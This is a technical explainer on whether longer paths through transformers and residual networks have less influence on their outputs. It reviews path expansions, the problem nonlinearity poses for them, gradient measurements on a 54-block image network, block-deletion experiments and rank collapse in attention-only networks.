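# Whether longer computational paths through a transformer matter less to its output

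## What a path is and what it would mean for its influence to decay

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely that token is to come next. A last step turns the logits into probabilities. The model computes the logits by passing the text through a stack of layers. Because every layer has a bypass, a signal can take a very large number of paths through the stack, some passing through many parts of the network and others through almost none. Researchers studying how a model produces a given behaviour cannot inspect every path, so they often assume that longer paths matter less, and they stop following a path once its measured effect is small.

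The embedding turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer adds to. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes how strongly the current token should draw on each earlier token (its attention pattern), mixes the vectors from those positions in those proportions, and adds the result to the stream. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a small network with one layer of hidden neurons that processes each position separately and also adds its output to the stream. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream into logits.

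The residual stream at any point is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier components. Within a layer, each attention head adds its own output to this sum. Programmers usually stack the heads' results and multiply them by one large matrix, but Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, split that matrix into one piece per head and got the same output. A single head or a single MLP can therefore serve as the unit in what follows.

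A path is a route from the embedding to the logits through a chosen sequence of these components, skipping the rest. Its length is the number of components on it. The direct path has length zero and runs straight from the embedding to the unembedding. It carries no information from other positions, so it can only represent which token tends to follow the current one. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Obama" following "Barack".

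Researchers find out what a part of the network does by changing it and measuring the effect on the logits. Ablation removes a component's output or replaces it with a fixed value. Counterfactual patching replaces it with the output that the same component computes on a slightly different prompt, such as one with two names swapped, so that only the information about the names changes. Both methods are too coarse for studying a single path, because a network of n blocks has 2ⁿ paths and deleting one block removes half of them, as *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) points out for image networks. Path patching is narrower. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) describes it as picking a sending head and a set of receiving components, then measuring how the connection between them changes the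 logits across pairs of original and altered prompts.

### Counting paths in a linear network

Paths are easiest to define where every block is linear, meaning that it multiplies its input by a fixed matrix. ("Block" here stands for anything that takes in the stream and adds its output back.) Let x be the embedding and let two blocks have the matrices A₁ and A₂. After the first block the stream holds x + A₁x. The second block takes in all of that and adds its own product:

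x + A₁x + A₂(x + A₁x) = x + A₁x + A₂x + A₂A₁x

Each of the four terms corresponds to one path. x is the direct path, A₁x and A₂x pass through one block each, and A₂A₁x passes through both. A third block would double the number of paths again, since each existing path could either enter it or skip it. With L blocks there are 2^L paths. The number of paths of length k is the binomial coefficient C(L,k), which counts the ways to choose k blocks out of L. Twelve blocks give 4,096 paths, of which one passes through all twelve blocks and 924 pass through exactly six.

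In a linear network, the output is exactly the sum of the path terms. Each term is a matrix, and we can compute its norm, a measure of its overall size. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, suggest this norm as one way to rank paths by importance.

Elhage and colleagues apply the same expansion to small transformers, which they first have to simplify by leaving out the MLPs and the layer normalisation (a step that rescales the stream before each component uses it). Attention patterns depend nonlinearly on the text, so they run the model once, record the patterns and then hold them fixed. With the patterns fixed, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, and the product of layers multiplies out into end-to-end paths. A path through two heads in successive layers acts like one extra head, which they call a virtual attention head.

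Freezing the attention patterns hides some of the influence between heads. An early head can change what information a later head moves, and the expansion keeps this effect. The early head can also change where the later head attends, but that effect is contained in the frozen pattern and doesn't appear in any path term.

### Why the sum fails when blocks are nonlinear

In a real transformer, the MLPs, attention patterns and normalisation are all nonlinear. For a nonlinear function f, f(x + y) generally differs from f(x) + f(y). For example, if a neuron outputs 0 until its input exceeds 1 and then outputs the excess, two paths that each deliver 0.6 produce 0 separately and 0.2 together. It is then unclear how much of the 0.2 to attribute to each path. Removing either path while keeping the other reduces the output by the full 0.2, so the two reductions add up to 0.4, twice the original output.

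This is an easy thing to overlook. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The residual expansion*, proposed to write a whole transformer as a sum of feedforward paths, each a nonlinear function of the input. For one layer it amounted to

(MLP + Id) ∘ (Att + Id) = MLP∘Att + MLP + Att + Id

where Att is the attention step, Id leaves the stream as it is, and ∘ means that the function on the right acts first. A commenter, Joseph Miller, first took the formula to match a view he already knew, then read the post again and objected. The MLP receives the sum of the embedding and the attention output, and an MLP applied to a sum does not split into two separate applications. The post's author agreed and put a note at the top to say that the maths was wrong.

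Miller's reply also described two ways to break down the computation that remain exact. The first is to split the stream at any point into the outputs of all earlier components, which works because the stream is their sum. The second is to draw the network as a tree with a separate branch for each path, as Veit and colleagues do. For two blocks, their formula contains f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)), with the sum still inside the function. The tree separates the paths, but it does not imply that the output is the sum of what each path would produce alone.

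Taylor (2024), in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, calls the expansion "not technically true as written" but considers the nonlinearities in attention fairly mild. He thinks MLPs would need some kind of linearisation.

Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, work out what a linearised path looks like. They multiply every block by a small number λ and expand in powers of λ. The terms in λ² are F′ⱼ(z)Fᵢ(z), where z is the encoded input, Fᵢ is an earlier block, Fⱼ is a later one, and F′ⱼ is the derivative of Fⱼ. Each term applies the later block's derivative at z to the earlier block's output, which is different from applying the later block to that output alone. Higher-order terms involve higher derivatives and become hard to interpret. Their order also stops matching path length, since a network of two nonlinear blocks already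 has terms in λ³. Dherin and Munn therefore give C(n,k) only as a lower bound on the number of terms of order k.

Chen and colleagues keep the blocks at full strength and accept a remainder. They use jets, which are like truncated Taylor series (polynomials that approximate a function near a chosen centre) but yield a function instead of a number. In a network with an attention block followed by an MLP, the MLP receives the sum of the embedding and the attention output. The method replaces the MLP's response to this sum with a weighted mix of two polynomials, one centred on the embedding and the other on the attention output, with weights that add up to 1. Each polynomial belongs to one path. Repeating this for the final normalisation gives four input-to-output terms, as in the linear case, plus the remainder, which is the part of the output that the polynomials don't capture.

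The remainder need not vanish as the polynomials get longer, because the distance between each centre and the actual sum does not change. In a linear network the remainder is zero. Chen and colleagues say their expansions rewrite the network and are not meant to approximate it in any strict sense. The expansions are not unique, since the analyst chooses the centres and the weights. In practice the fit can be good. Over 100 sentences, for several GPT models, the expanded logits had an average cosine similarity close to 1 with the true ones, which means they pointed in nearly the same direction. However, those expansions were coarser than the full set of 2^L paths, and cosine similarity ignores differences in size.

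Gradients avoid this problem because they measure how much the output would change if the input changed slightly, and for tiny changes every smooth block behaves like a matrix. The chain rule multiplies those matrices just as in the linear network, so the gradient splits exactly into 2^L path terms, as Chen and colleagues mention in a footnote. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) similarly notes that shared stretches of path need no special treatment for signed, locally linear quantities, because the contributions along different paths add. But a gradient only describes small changes around one input. It can be zero for a component that the output depends on heavily, for instance when a neuron has saturated.

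Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, use gradients to measure the effects of large changes as well as small ones. They move the input in a straight line from a baseline, such as a blank image, to the real input, and integrate the product of the slopes on each path as the input changes. The resulting contributions sum exactly to the change in output. For the neuron with the two inputs of 0.6 and a baseline of zero, each path contributes 0.1, which is also the average of how much removing it lowers the output when the other path is present (0.2) and absent (0). Path patching would give 0.2 or 0 depending on the context. The two methods agree in a linear network, but in a nonlinear one the effect of a path depends on the method used to measure it, and so does any claim about how effects change with path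 length.

*Do ResNets Route?* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice can matter in two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, which have 8 and 16 residual blocks. Yan, Chen and colleagues switched off every possible subset of blocks and recorded the logits each time, using 256 subsets on 10,000 images for the smaller network and 65,536 subsets on 1,000 images for the larger. Adding the outputs of all 256 reduced networks gave logits about 79 times too large, and averaging them gave the same top class as the intact network on only 0.6% of images. This failure gives little evidence about nonlinearity, because a linear network would fail the same test. Each reduced network still contains all the shorter paths through its remaining blocks, so the sum counts the direct path 256 times.

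To correct for the double counting, Yan and colleagues computed what appears only when all the blocks in a set are on, after subtracting everything that smaller subsets already explain. In a linear network, this quantity is exactly the path through those blocks. In the real networks, it measures the blocks' joint interaction, which did not decay as the sets grew. The total of the squared interactions peaked at sets of five blocks in ResNet-18 and ten in ResNet-34. The average per set rose with the number of blocks and was largest for the full set.

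Large interaction values should be read with caution. An interaction among eight blocks combines 256 outputs with alternating signs, many of them from badly damaged networks unlike any seen in training, so large values can arise that mostly cancel. The paper warns that its squared totals are not shares of the logits explained. It also proves that when the blocks are smooth and their outputs are scaled by a small enough λ, a k-way interaction is at most a constant times λᵏ. This is a kind of decay theorem, but the trained networks did not operate in that regime. At λ = 0.5, ResNet-18 kept its original top prediction on only about 5% of images.

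### Three claims about decay

People who say that long paths matter less may have any of these in mind:

- **Per-path decay.** A single path has less effect the longer it is.
- **Decay of the total by length.** All the paths of length k, taken together, have less effect as k grows.
- **The pruning bound.** When a search has traced a path back from the logits to some component, none of the full paths that extend it (its completions) has a larger effect than the partial path already measured.

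Per-path decay does not imply decay of the total, and decay of the total does not imply the pruning bound. Small linear examples, where a path's effect is undisputed, show both.

If each of 12 linear blocks multiplies its input by 0.3, a path through k of them has weight 0.3ᵏ, so the weight of a single path decays exponentially with its length. The total for all paths of a given length also depends on how many there are and how they combine.

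| Length k | Number of paths | Weight of one path | Total, all in the same direction | Typical total, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 12 | 0.3 | 3.6 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 66 | 0.09 | 5.9 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 220 | 0.027 | 5.9 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 495 | 0.0081 | 4.0 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 792 | 0.0024 | 1.9 | 0.07 |

If all paths push the output in the same direction, paths of length two and three contribute the most. The sum over all lengths is 1.3¹², about 23.3. The direct path and the twelve paths of length one are individually the strongest, but together they supply only about a fifth of that total.

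Now suppose each block also rotates the vector in a random direction in a space of many dimensions. Each path is the same size as before, but the paths now partly cancel, so a sum of N of them is typically only √N times as large as one. The total for each path length therefore falls from length one onwards, and paths of length greater than three hardly matter.

When the blocks' multipliers differ in sign, the total for paths of a given length can drop to zero and then become nonzero again as the length increases. If six of the blocks multiply by 0.3 and the other six by −0.3, the paths of each odd length cancel exactly, while the paths of length two sum to −0.54.

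The outcome also depends on how strong each block is relative to the depth of the network. With a factor of 1/12 instead of 0.3, the totals for lengths zero to three would be about 1, 1, 0.46 and 0.13 even if every path pointed the same way. Dherin and Munn arrive at this 1/n scaling as a way to counter the explosion in the number of terms, and they show that it allows very deep networks to train without normalisation. In their experiments, however, factors nearer 1/√n gave better test accuracy. For 12 blocks, 1/√n is 0.29, close to the 0.3 used in the table, and at that strength the outcome depends on whether the paths point the same way.

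Measuring single paths cannot show what long paths do together. *Attention is Not All You Need* (2021) goes from an exponential decay in the effectiveness of paths to suggesting that models dominated by long paths are less efficient. It presents this as a hypothesis, which seems right. Taylor also gives a reason to hope that short paths dominate in transformers, but says that somebody has to check. The reason is that each head adds to only a small part of the stream's many dimensions, so heads in different layers can mostly avoid interfering with each other.

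The pruning bound instead concerns what we can infer from a partial path about its completions. For example, let the stream be a single number that starts at 1. Three attention heads in one layer each multiply it by −0.3 and add the result to the stream, so together they add −0.9 and leave 0.1. An MLP then multiplies this 0.1 by 0.3 and adds the result, 0.03, for an output of 0.13.

Here each added component multiplies the size of a single path's effect by 0.3. The total effect at each length also shrinks in size, from 1 for the direct path to 0.6 for length one and 0.27 for length two. In a search backwards from the output, the partial path that ends at the MLP has a measured effect of 0.03, since that is all the MLP adds. Its completions are the path from the embedding straight into the MLP, with an effect of 0.3, and three paths that go through a head first, with effects of −0.09 each.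 All four effects are larger in size than that of the partial path, but a search that drops anything below 0.05 would discard the MLP and never reach them.

Liu and colleagues found cancellation of this sort in a trained network, a small classifier of handwritten digits with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. One neuron in the first hidden layer was active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the logit for 3. That neuron connects to the output through 128 × 128 = 16,384 paths. Many of these were strong, but the positive and negative ones nearly cancelled. The case shows that a small measured effect at a neuron can hide large effects along the paths through it. It is not evidence about whether influence decays with path length, because all paths in such a network have the same length.

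Their own search does not assume the pruning bound. It builds paths from the input side, computes a ceiling on the contribution of every possible completion of each partial path, and always extends the partial path with the highest ceiling. Once the path with the highest ceiling is complete, no unexplored path can be stronger. The search worked on a network with about 10²⁸ paths, but they have no guarantee that it stays fast in the worst case, and they tested it on networks far smaller and simpler than a language model.

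### Length depends on what one counts

Studies also measure path length in different units. Veit and colleagues count residual blocks, of which their 110-layer network has 54. Liu and colleagues trace paths through single neurons. Other work counts edges (the connections between components) or features (directions in a network's activity that stand for a recognisable property of the text).

Even within one model, the number of paths and their average length depend on what counts as a unit. GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP. If all the heads in a layer count as one block, there are 24 blocks and about 17 million paths, with an average length of 12. If each head counts separately, a path has 13 options at every attention step (one of the heads, or the bypass) and two at every MLP. There are then roughly 10¹⁷ paths, even without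 distinguishing token positions, with an average length of about 17. The longest path has length 24 either way, but a path of length 12, which is average when heads are grouped, is rather short when they are counted separately.

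## Gradient by path length in a 54-block image network

The claim that long paths matter less goes back to Veit and colleagues, who in 2016 studied residual networks that classify images, not transformers. They measured the gradients that adjust the networks' weights during training.

Veit and colleagues trained a 110-layer residual network, which has the same kind of bypass as a transformer, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. Each of the network's 54 blocks holds two convolutional layers, which compute each output value from a small patch of the image. Training works backwards from the error at the output to compute the gradient, which indicates how each weight should change. In a deep network without bypasses, the gradient tends to shrink at every layer until very little reaches the early ones. Veit and colleagues concluded that bypasses help because they give the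 gradient short paths to the input.

### The measurement

To isolate one path, Veit and colleagues ran a batch of training images through the whole trained network, then picked k of the 54 blocks at random for the backward pass. They sent the gradient through only the layers in those k blocks and only the bypass in the other 54 − k, and recorded its norm at the input. They repeated this 1,000 times for each k. Because the forward pass used the intact network, each measurement is the norm of exactly one path's term in the chain rule.

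The gradient norm fell roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. Veit and colleagues multiplied the average norm at each path length by the number of paths of that length to get the total gradient for that length. Over 95% of paths pass through 19 to 35 blocks, but the norm falls so quickly with length that almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths.

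The paper doesn't give the factor by which one more block shrinks the gradient, but we can estimate it roughly. If each block multiplies the gradient's norm by g, the paths of length k contribute C(54,k)gᵏ in total. These terms are proportional to a binomial distribution with probability g/(1 + g), so the average path length, weighted by gradient, is 54g/(1 + g). Setting this equal to 11, the middle of the range from 5 to 17, gives g = 11/43, or about 0.26. The standard deviation is then about 3, and two standard deviations either side of 11 give 5 and 17 again, so a constant factor seems to describe the result fairly well.

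With this factor, the direct path is the strongest single path. A path through eleven blocks carries about 0.3 millionths as much gradient as the direct path, but there are some 96 billion such paths. All the paths of fewer than five blocks together supply less than 1% of the total, so a search that stopped after four blocks would miss nearly all the gradient this method counts. The study supports per-path decay, at least on average, but not the idea that the shortest paths dominate. "Relatively shallow" in the paper's title means shallow compared with 54 blocks.

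We also learn little about individual paths from the average. A sample of 1,000 paths out of 96 billion could easily miss a few unusually strong ones, and anyone trying to find which paths produce a behaviour would be looking for those.

### Whether the gradients add up

Multiplying the average norm by the number of paths gives the norm of the total gradient only if all the gradients point the same way. If they point in random directions, as in the last column of the 12-block table, the product overestimates the total. With the same factor of 0.26, the total then peaks at a length of three blocks instead of eleven, and paths of seven blocks or fewer supply about 98% of the squared norm. The measured norms are consistent with either case.

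A backward pass could measure the totals directly by keeping a separate running gradient for each path length and adding to it at every block. This would take a few dozen times the usual computation. Veit and colleagues report only the product of norm and count.

Later work gives some mixed hints about cancellation. Dherin and Munn expand the squared size of a network's derivative with respect to its input. To first order, this is the squared size of the direct path's term plus a cross term between the direct path and the paths through one block. The cross term can be negative, and the one-block paths then partly cancel the direct one. In their experiments with 16 blocks, the squared derivative fell once they scaled the blocks up past a certain point. But they trained a separate network for each scale, so the fall may not come from cancellation.

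*Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) compared each block's output with the gradient of the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) at the same point. The cosine between the two was negative for every block, so to a first approximation, each block moves the representation in a direction that lowers the loss. This suggests that the blocks reinforce one another. However, a block's output combines contributions from all earlier paths, so the result doesn't separate long paths from short ones.

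### From training gradients to predictions

Since gradients only describe small changes, a path with a small training gradient may still contribute a good deal to the class scores.

*The exploding gradient problem demystified* (2017) comes closer to testing predictions, though on 51-layer networks without bypasses. The experiment replaced the lower layers of a trained network with a first-order expansion around their untrained state, which removes the joint effects of what three or more of those layers have learned. One type of network, cut to a depth of 15 in this way, still had a lower training error than two other types at full depth, so it made little use of those joint effects. But the experiment deliberately used types of network that train badly, and all of them had high error rates.

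As a check, Veit and colleagues trained a new network using only 23 randomly chosen blocks in each batch. Its error rate was 5.96%, against 6.10% for the normally trained network, a difference that was not statistically significant. Training evidently does not need paths of more than 23 blocks. They chose 23 because the paths through 23 blocks have an average length of 11.5, close to the average of 11 for the effective paths in the full network. However, the 11.5 is a plain average over paths, while the 11 weights each path by its gradient. If the factor of 0.26 also held with 23 blocks, the weighted average would be only about 4.7. The experiment also does not show how much long paths contribute when a normally trained network classifies an image.

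Abdi and Nahavandi (2016), in *Multi-Residual Networks*, removed the long paths by building a 14-layer network with ten parallel functions in each block. Its error rate on CIFAR-10 was 6.42%, compared with a published 6.37% for a 110-layer residual network with the same number of weights. An 8-layer version with the same number of weights did worse, at 7.37%. The task therefore needs some depth but not very long paths. A deep network may still use long paths for something that a wide one does another way.

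The rate of decay also varies between networks. Wu, Shen and van den Hengel (2016), in *Wider or Deeper*, repeated the gradient measurement and found decay in standard residual networks of 101, 110 and 152 layers. In their own network of 17 wide blocks, gradient size varied less with path length. They kept it short because they thought blocks beyond the effective length wouldn't train properly together. It misclassified 19.2% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, compared with 21.8% for the 152-layer network. But it was also much wider, so path length may not be the reason for the improvement.

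Decay may also change during training. Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, derive a formula of the same form as the one above. They find that the dominant path length in a very deep residual network is a fraction β/(1 + β) of the depth, where β grows with the width of the network and the scale of its weights. When the weights are initialized in a common way, β is below 1, so the dominant length is less than half the depth. They argue that the scale of the weights grows during training, which makes longer paths more important. The derivation relies on strong simplifications, such as assuming that each neuron switches on or off independently of the others. They illustrated the growth in scale with a ten-layer network and artificial data.

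People citing the 2016 result sometimes leave out the weighting by gradient. *The Effective Depth Paradox* (2026) defines effective depth as the average path length and cites Veit and colleagues for the assumption that all paths contribute equally. That definition would give the 54-block network an effective depth of 27 blocks, but the 2016 measurement showed that the paths contribute unequally.

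### What happens when blocks are deleted

Veit and colleagues also deleted blocks from trained networks. Deleting any layer of a 15-layer VGG network, an older design without bypasses, reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting one block from the 110-layer residual network usually made no noticeable difference, though deleting a block that lowers the image's resolution did modest damage. A 200-layer network trained on ImageNet gave similar results. The error rose smoothly as they deleted more blocks, reaching about 20% after ten deletions. It also rose smoothly when they swapped pairs of blocks.

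They took this as a sign that a residual network behaves like an ensemble, a group of models that predict jointly. VGG has a single path, so any deletion breaks it. A residual network that loses one block keeps half its paths. The lost paths are mostly long ones, because a path survives only if it avoids the deleted block, and long paths are less likely to do so.

Deleting blocks also removes most of the effective paths. Veit and colleagues give the fraction of paths of length k that survive d deletions as C(54 − d,k)/C(54,k). After ten deletions, about 34% of paths of length five remain, 8% of those of length eleven and 1.5% of those of length seventeen. With a factor of 0.26 per block, about 90% of the summed gradient norm would be gone, yet the network still classified about 80% of images correctly. An ensemble could tolerate this loss if the remaining paths mostly agreed on the class.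 In that case, the test shows that paths of all lengths are redundant, and it is weak evidence that long paths in particular don't matter.

The ensemble interpretation also has problems. The paths share weights, as Dherin and Munn note, whereas the members of an ordinary ensemble are separate models. Wu and colleagues add that, because the blocks are nonlinear, a network of n blocks is a sum of only n + 1 terms, one for the input and one for each block, so the number of members grows linearly with depth rather than exponentially.

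In *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) propose that the first block in a stage (a run of blocks working at the same resolution) makes a rough estimate of a set of features, and that the later blocks refine it. This would explain, without counting paths, how a block can still work when a deletion has changed its input. If one of the later blocks is missing, the next receives a slightly worse version of its usual input and can do much the same job. Blocks within a stage can swap places for the same reason. Damage should be greater where the network moves to a new stage, and Veit and colleagues found that it was.

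Greff and colleagues tested the idea by comparing the features after each block with those at the end of its stage, using 5,000 images and a 50-layer network. In the first three of the four stages, the average difference was close to zero, and in every stage the spread of the differences narrowed from block to block, as one would expect if the blocks were refining an estimate. But in the last stage, the earlier blocks' values were too low on average.

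The small size of the block outputs also fits this account. In *Multi-level Residual Networks from Dynamical Systems View*, Chang, Meng and colleagues (2017) trained a 110-layer network and found that most blocks, apart from the first in each stage, add very little relative to the size of their input. Deleting a block removes only that small addition and its effects on later blocks. They also found that the average size of a block's output is roughly inversely proportional to the number of blocks. A very deep network can therefore tolerate the loss of a block simply because each block contributes little.

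Jastrzębski and colleagues provide the most informative comparison between the two accounts. Their 110-layer network tolerated single-block deletions, as before. They also built networks of 10 and 30 blocks with only one convolutional layer outside the residual blocks. In these networks, the first few blocks changed the representation a great deal, the first by up to twice the representation's original size. Deleting the first block was catastrophic, but deleting most of the later blocks had little effect.

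Counting paths can't explain this difference, because deleting a block removes the same number of paths at each length whether the block is first or last. The blocks differed in how much they changed the representation.

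## Accuracy of isolated paths in small self-attention networks

Attention, which the image networks above lack, gives a separate reason to expect long paths to matter less. Each head takes a weighted average over tokens, so a path through many heads averages repeatedly, which tends to remove the differences between tokens. Yihe Dong, Jean-Baptiste Cordonnier and Andreas Loukas made this argument precise in *Attention is Not All You Need*. They also trained three small networks and tested how well paths of a single length could do the task on their own.

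### Paths made of attention heads

Dong and colleagues leave out the MLPs and represent the text as a matrix X with one row per token. Each head outputs PXW, where P is the head's attention pattern. P has one row of weights per token, and each row adds up to 1. W changes every token's vector in the same way and moves nothing between tokens.

If the patterns stay fixed at their values from the full run, as in the expansion by Elhage and colleagues, the output is a sum with one term per path, apart from biases that add the same vector to every token. A path through l heads, numbered from first to last, contributes

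P_path X W_path = (P_l ⋯ P₂P₁) X (W₁W₂ ⋯ W_l)

In every layer, a path takes either the bypass or one of H heads. A network of L layers therefore has (H + 1)^L paths, and C(L,l)H^l of them have length l.

Each row of P_path also sums to 1 and has no negative entries, so a long path mixes tokens in the same way as a single head. If all the rows of P_path are the same, the path adds the same vector at every token.

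### Rank collapse

When all tokens have the same vector, X has rank one, meaning its rows are all multiples of a single vector. In rank collapse, X approaches this state. Dong and colleagues prove that this can happen extremely fast in a network without bypasses or MLPs.

The speed comes from feedback between the vectors and the attention patterns. Suppose that all the tokens' vectors are close to a common vector x. A head computes a score for each pair of tokens, and softmax turns each token's scores into weights. Adding the same amount to all of a token's scores doesn't change its weights. Apart from such amounts, the scores have two parts. One depends only on the token that supplies the information, so it gives every token the same pattern. The other is a product of two differences from x, one for each token in the pair. Only this product makes two tokens' patterns differ, and it becomes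 a hundred times smaller when the differences become ten times smaller. Both parts shrink as the tokens become more alike, so the patterns also become flatter.

Two tokens with the same attention pattern receive the same average. The difference between any two tokens' outputs is limited by the difference between their patterns multiplied by the differences among the vectors being averaged. The differences between outputs are therefore at most proportional to the cube of the differences between inputs.

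Let r measure how far X is from a matrix with identical rows. One layer turns r into at most cr³, where c = 4Hβ/√d. Here d is the number of dimensions in which a head compares tokens, and β is a ceiling on the size of each head's weights. After L layers,

r_L ≤ c^((3^L − 1)/2) · r₀^(3^L)

Dong and colleagues call this convergence doubly exponential, since the depth L sits in the exponent of an exponent.

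Multiplying both sides by √c gives √c·r_L ≤ (√c·r₀)^(3^L), so the upper bound falls with depth only if √c·r₀ is below 1. If √c·r₀ is 0.9, the bound drops to 0.73, 0.39, 0.06 and 0.0002 over four layers. If √c·r₀ is 1.1, the bound rises to about 2,250 after four layers, and the theorem no longer rules anything out. One step of the proof also assumes that eᶻ is at most 1 + 2z, which fails once z exceeds about 1.26. The proof therefore doesn't cover heads where the token-specific part of the scores raises one token's weight relative to another's by a factor of more than about 3.5.

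Dong and colleagues also looked for collapse in experiments. They trained a single layer to predict the next positions of two points moving along opposite halves of a circle, then repeatedly fed its predictions back in, which is equivalent to running a deep network without bypasses between its layers. When the layer had neither an MLP nor a bypass of its own, the two points drifted together. The drift slowed as the layer's width rose from 32 to 128, and at 128 it was hardly visible. Adding an MLP or a bypass stopped or drastically slowed the drift. Dong and colleagues also removed the bypasses from BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, three language models from 2018 and 2019, and the tokens quickly became alike in all three. They caution that this gave the models' MLPs inputs very different from those in training.

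### Causal masks and layer normalisation

Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* that the proof only works if every token can attend to every other token. GPT-2 and most later language models use a causal mask, which limits each token to itself and earlier tokens. Wu and colleagues prove that pure attention still collapses with such a mask, but they obtain an ordinary exponential rate.

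To see why the mask matters, suppose there are two tokens and every head spreads its attention evenly. Without a mask, both tokens receive the same average, so the collapse is complete after one layer. With a causal mask, the first token keeps its own vector and the second receives half of each. After six layers, the second token's original vector still makes up 1/64 of its current one. The mask keeps the two tokens' attention patterns different however similar the tokens become, so the cubic feedback doesn't apply.

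With a causal mask, the upper bound that Wu and colleagues derive is multiplied by 1 − ε at each layer, where ε is the smallest weight that any token gives to a token it may attend to. If ε is 0.001, the bound falls by about 1% over twelve layers. The theorem is therefore compatible with very little collapse in a model whose heads put nearly all their weight on a few tokens.

Dong and colleagues also claimed that layer normalisation has no effect on rank collapse, because its rescaling could be merged into W. Wu and colleagues found an error in this argument. Normalisation scales each token's vector by its own factor, so it multiplies X from the left, whereas W multiplies X from the right.

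They then constructed a case in which normalisation prevents collapse. It again has two tokens, a causal mask and evenly spread attention, and each vector has two numbers. The first token has settled at (0, 1), and the second starts at (−0.50, −0.87). W turns any vector (a, b) into (a, 2a + b). Averaging the second token with the first gives (−0.25, 0.07), which W turns into (−0.25, −0.43). This vector points in the same direction as the second token's starting vector but is half as long. Normalisation restores its length, so the second token returns to where it started and stays apart from the first. Without normalisation, it would move to (0, 1) as well.

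More generally, Wu and colleagues prove that with suitable weights, attention with normalisation can settle at any rank from one to full. But they also prove that tokens still collapse exponentially if the value matrices only rotate or reflect vectors. In randomly initialised versions of BERT, adding normalisation to pure attention was enough to keep the tokens apart. In the pretrained model, normalisation helped in combination with the other components. So normalisation can prevent collapse, contrary to the claim that it plays no role, but it doesn't always do so.

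Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, seems to come closer to the original claim. He proves that, under mild conditions, normalisation preserves the rank of the token vectors (after subtracting one token's vector from the others). But exact rank is a poor measure of collapse, because even nearly identical rows, such as (1, 0) and (1, 0.001), can have rank two. Arangath Joseph, Zeilinger and colleagues (2024), in *Lambda-Skip Connections*, note that the output has full rank with probability one after any finite number of layers, which is why most of this work measures the distance from identical rows. The same objection applies to Cirrincione's theorem that bypasses generically prevent collapse without MLPs, since even a tiny change can raise the exact rank.

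Other work with better measures also supports the importance of bypasses. Arangath Joseph and colleagues multiply the bypass by an adjustable factor and prove that a strong enough bypass keeps the distance from identical rows above a lower bound. That bound can shrink by a constant factor per layer, so the proof rules out doubly exponential collapse but not gradual collapse. *Force without transmission* (2026) describes experiments that deliberately collapsed small transformers by weakening their bypasses. Where normalisation happens also matters. According to *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026), networks that normalise the stream after adding a component's output to it start training close to collapse.

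### From whole networks to single paths

Trained transformers don't collapse completely. Wu and colleagues ran BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT on 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts and found that the token vectors kept full rank through all the layers, although they pointed in increasingly similar directions. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) also describes groups of aligned tokens in real transformers, rather than a single vector shared by all tokens. However, the direct path by itself carries the original differences between tokens to the end, so every long path could have collapsed even though the stream as a whole did not.

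The theorem doesn't establish that long paths collapse in this way. Its doubly exponential rate depends on attention patterns becoming the same once tokens are alike. In a network with bypasses, each head computes its pattern from the whole stream, where the tokens remain distinct, so how much a long path blurs them depends on the particular patterns along it. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the whole text removes all differences in one step, whereas a head that attends only to the previous token doesn't average at all. A path through five heads of the second kind carries information five positions forward with no blurring from attention. Dong and colleagues derive a bound for networks with bypasses, but they call it "vacuously large", and it doesn't show convergence.

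The theorem limits how much a collapsed path's output can differ between tokens, but not the size of the vector that all tokens receive. For example, a path could average over a whole French text and add the same large vector at every position, raising the logits of French words. This path has collapsed completely and can't help tell one position from another, but removing it could still change many predictions.

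A causal mask makes this example less likely for very long paths. The first token can attend only to itself, so repeated averaging pulls all the other tokens towards it. In the limit, all the tokens share a vector that depends only on the first token, though this vector can still be large.

Normalisation doesn't strengthen long paths relative to short ones in a network with skip connections either. It rescales the whole residual stream at a token, so it multiplies the contribution of every path reaching that point by the same factor, whatever the path's length.

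### Testing paths of one length

The theory does not determine how individual paths behave, so the experiment with isolated paths is the more direct evidence. *Attention is Not All You Need* reports this experiment for three tasks, each of which requires a label for every item in a sequence. In the memorisation task, the network had to learn random binary labels for the tokens of 500 English sentences. In the sorting task, it received eight letters and had to predict each letter's position in alphabetical order. In the convex hull task, it received ten points in a plane and had to decide which lay on their convex hull, the tightest convex outline around all ten.

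The networks had six layers, with two heads per layer for memorisation and sorting and three for the convex hull. Dong and colleagues trained each network normally. They then drew a random set of paths of the same length, summed their outputs, normalised the sum and used it alone to predict the labels. They did this for sets of several sizes and repeated each measurement five times.

Paths of length one were the most accurate, scoring above 0.8 for memorisation, 0.6 for sorting and 0.65 for the convex hull. Accuracy fell as the paths got longer, and long paths did little better than guessing. The direct path, which has length zero, carried no useful information about any of the tasks, probably because it has no access to the other items in the sequence.

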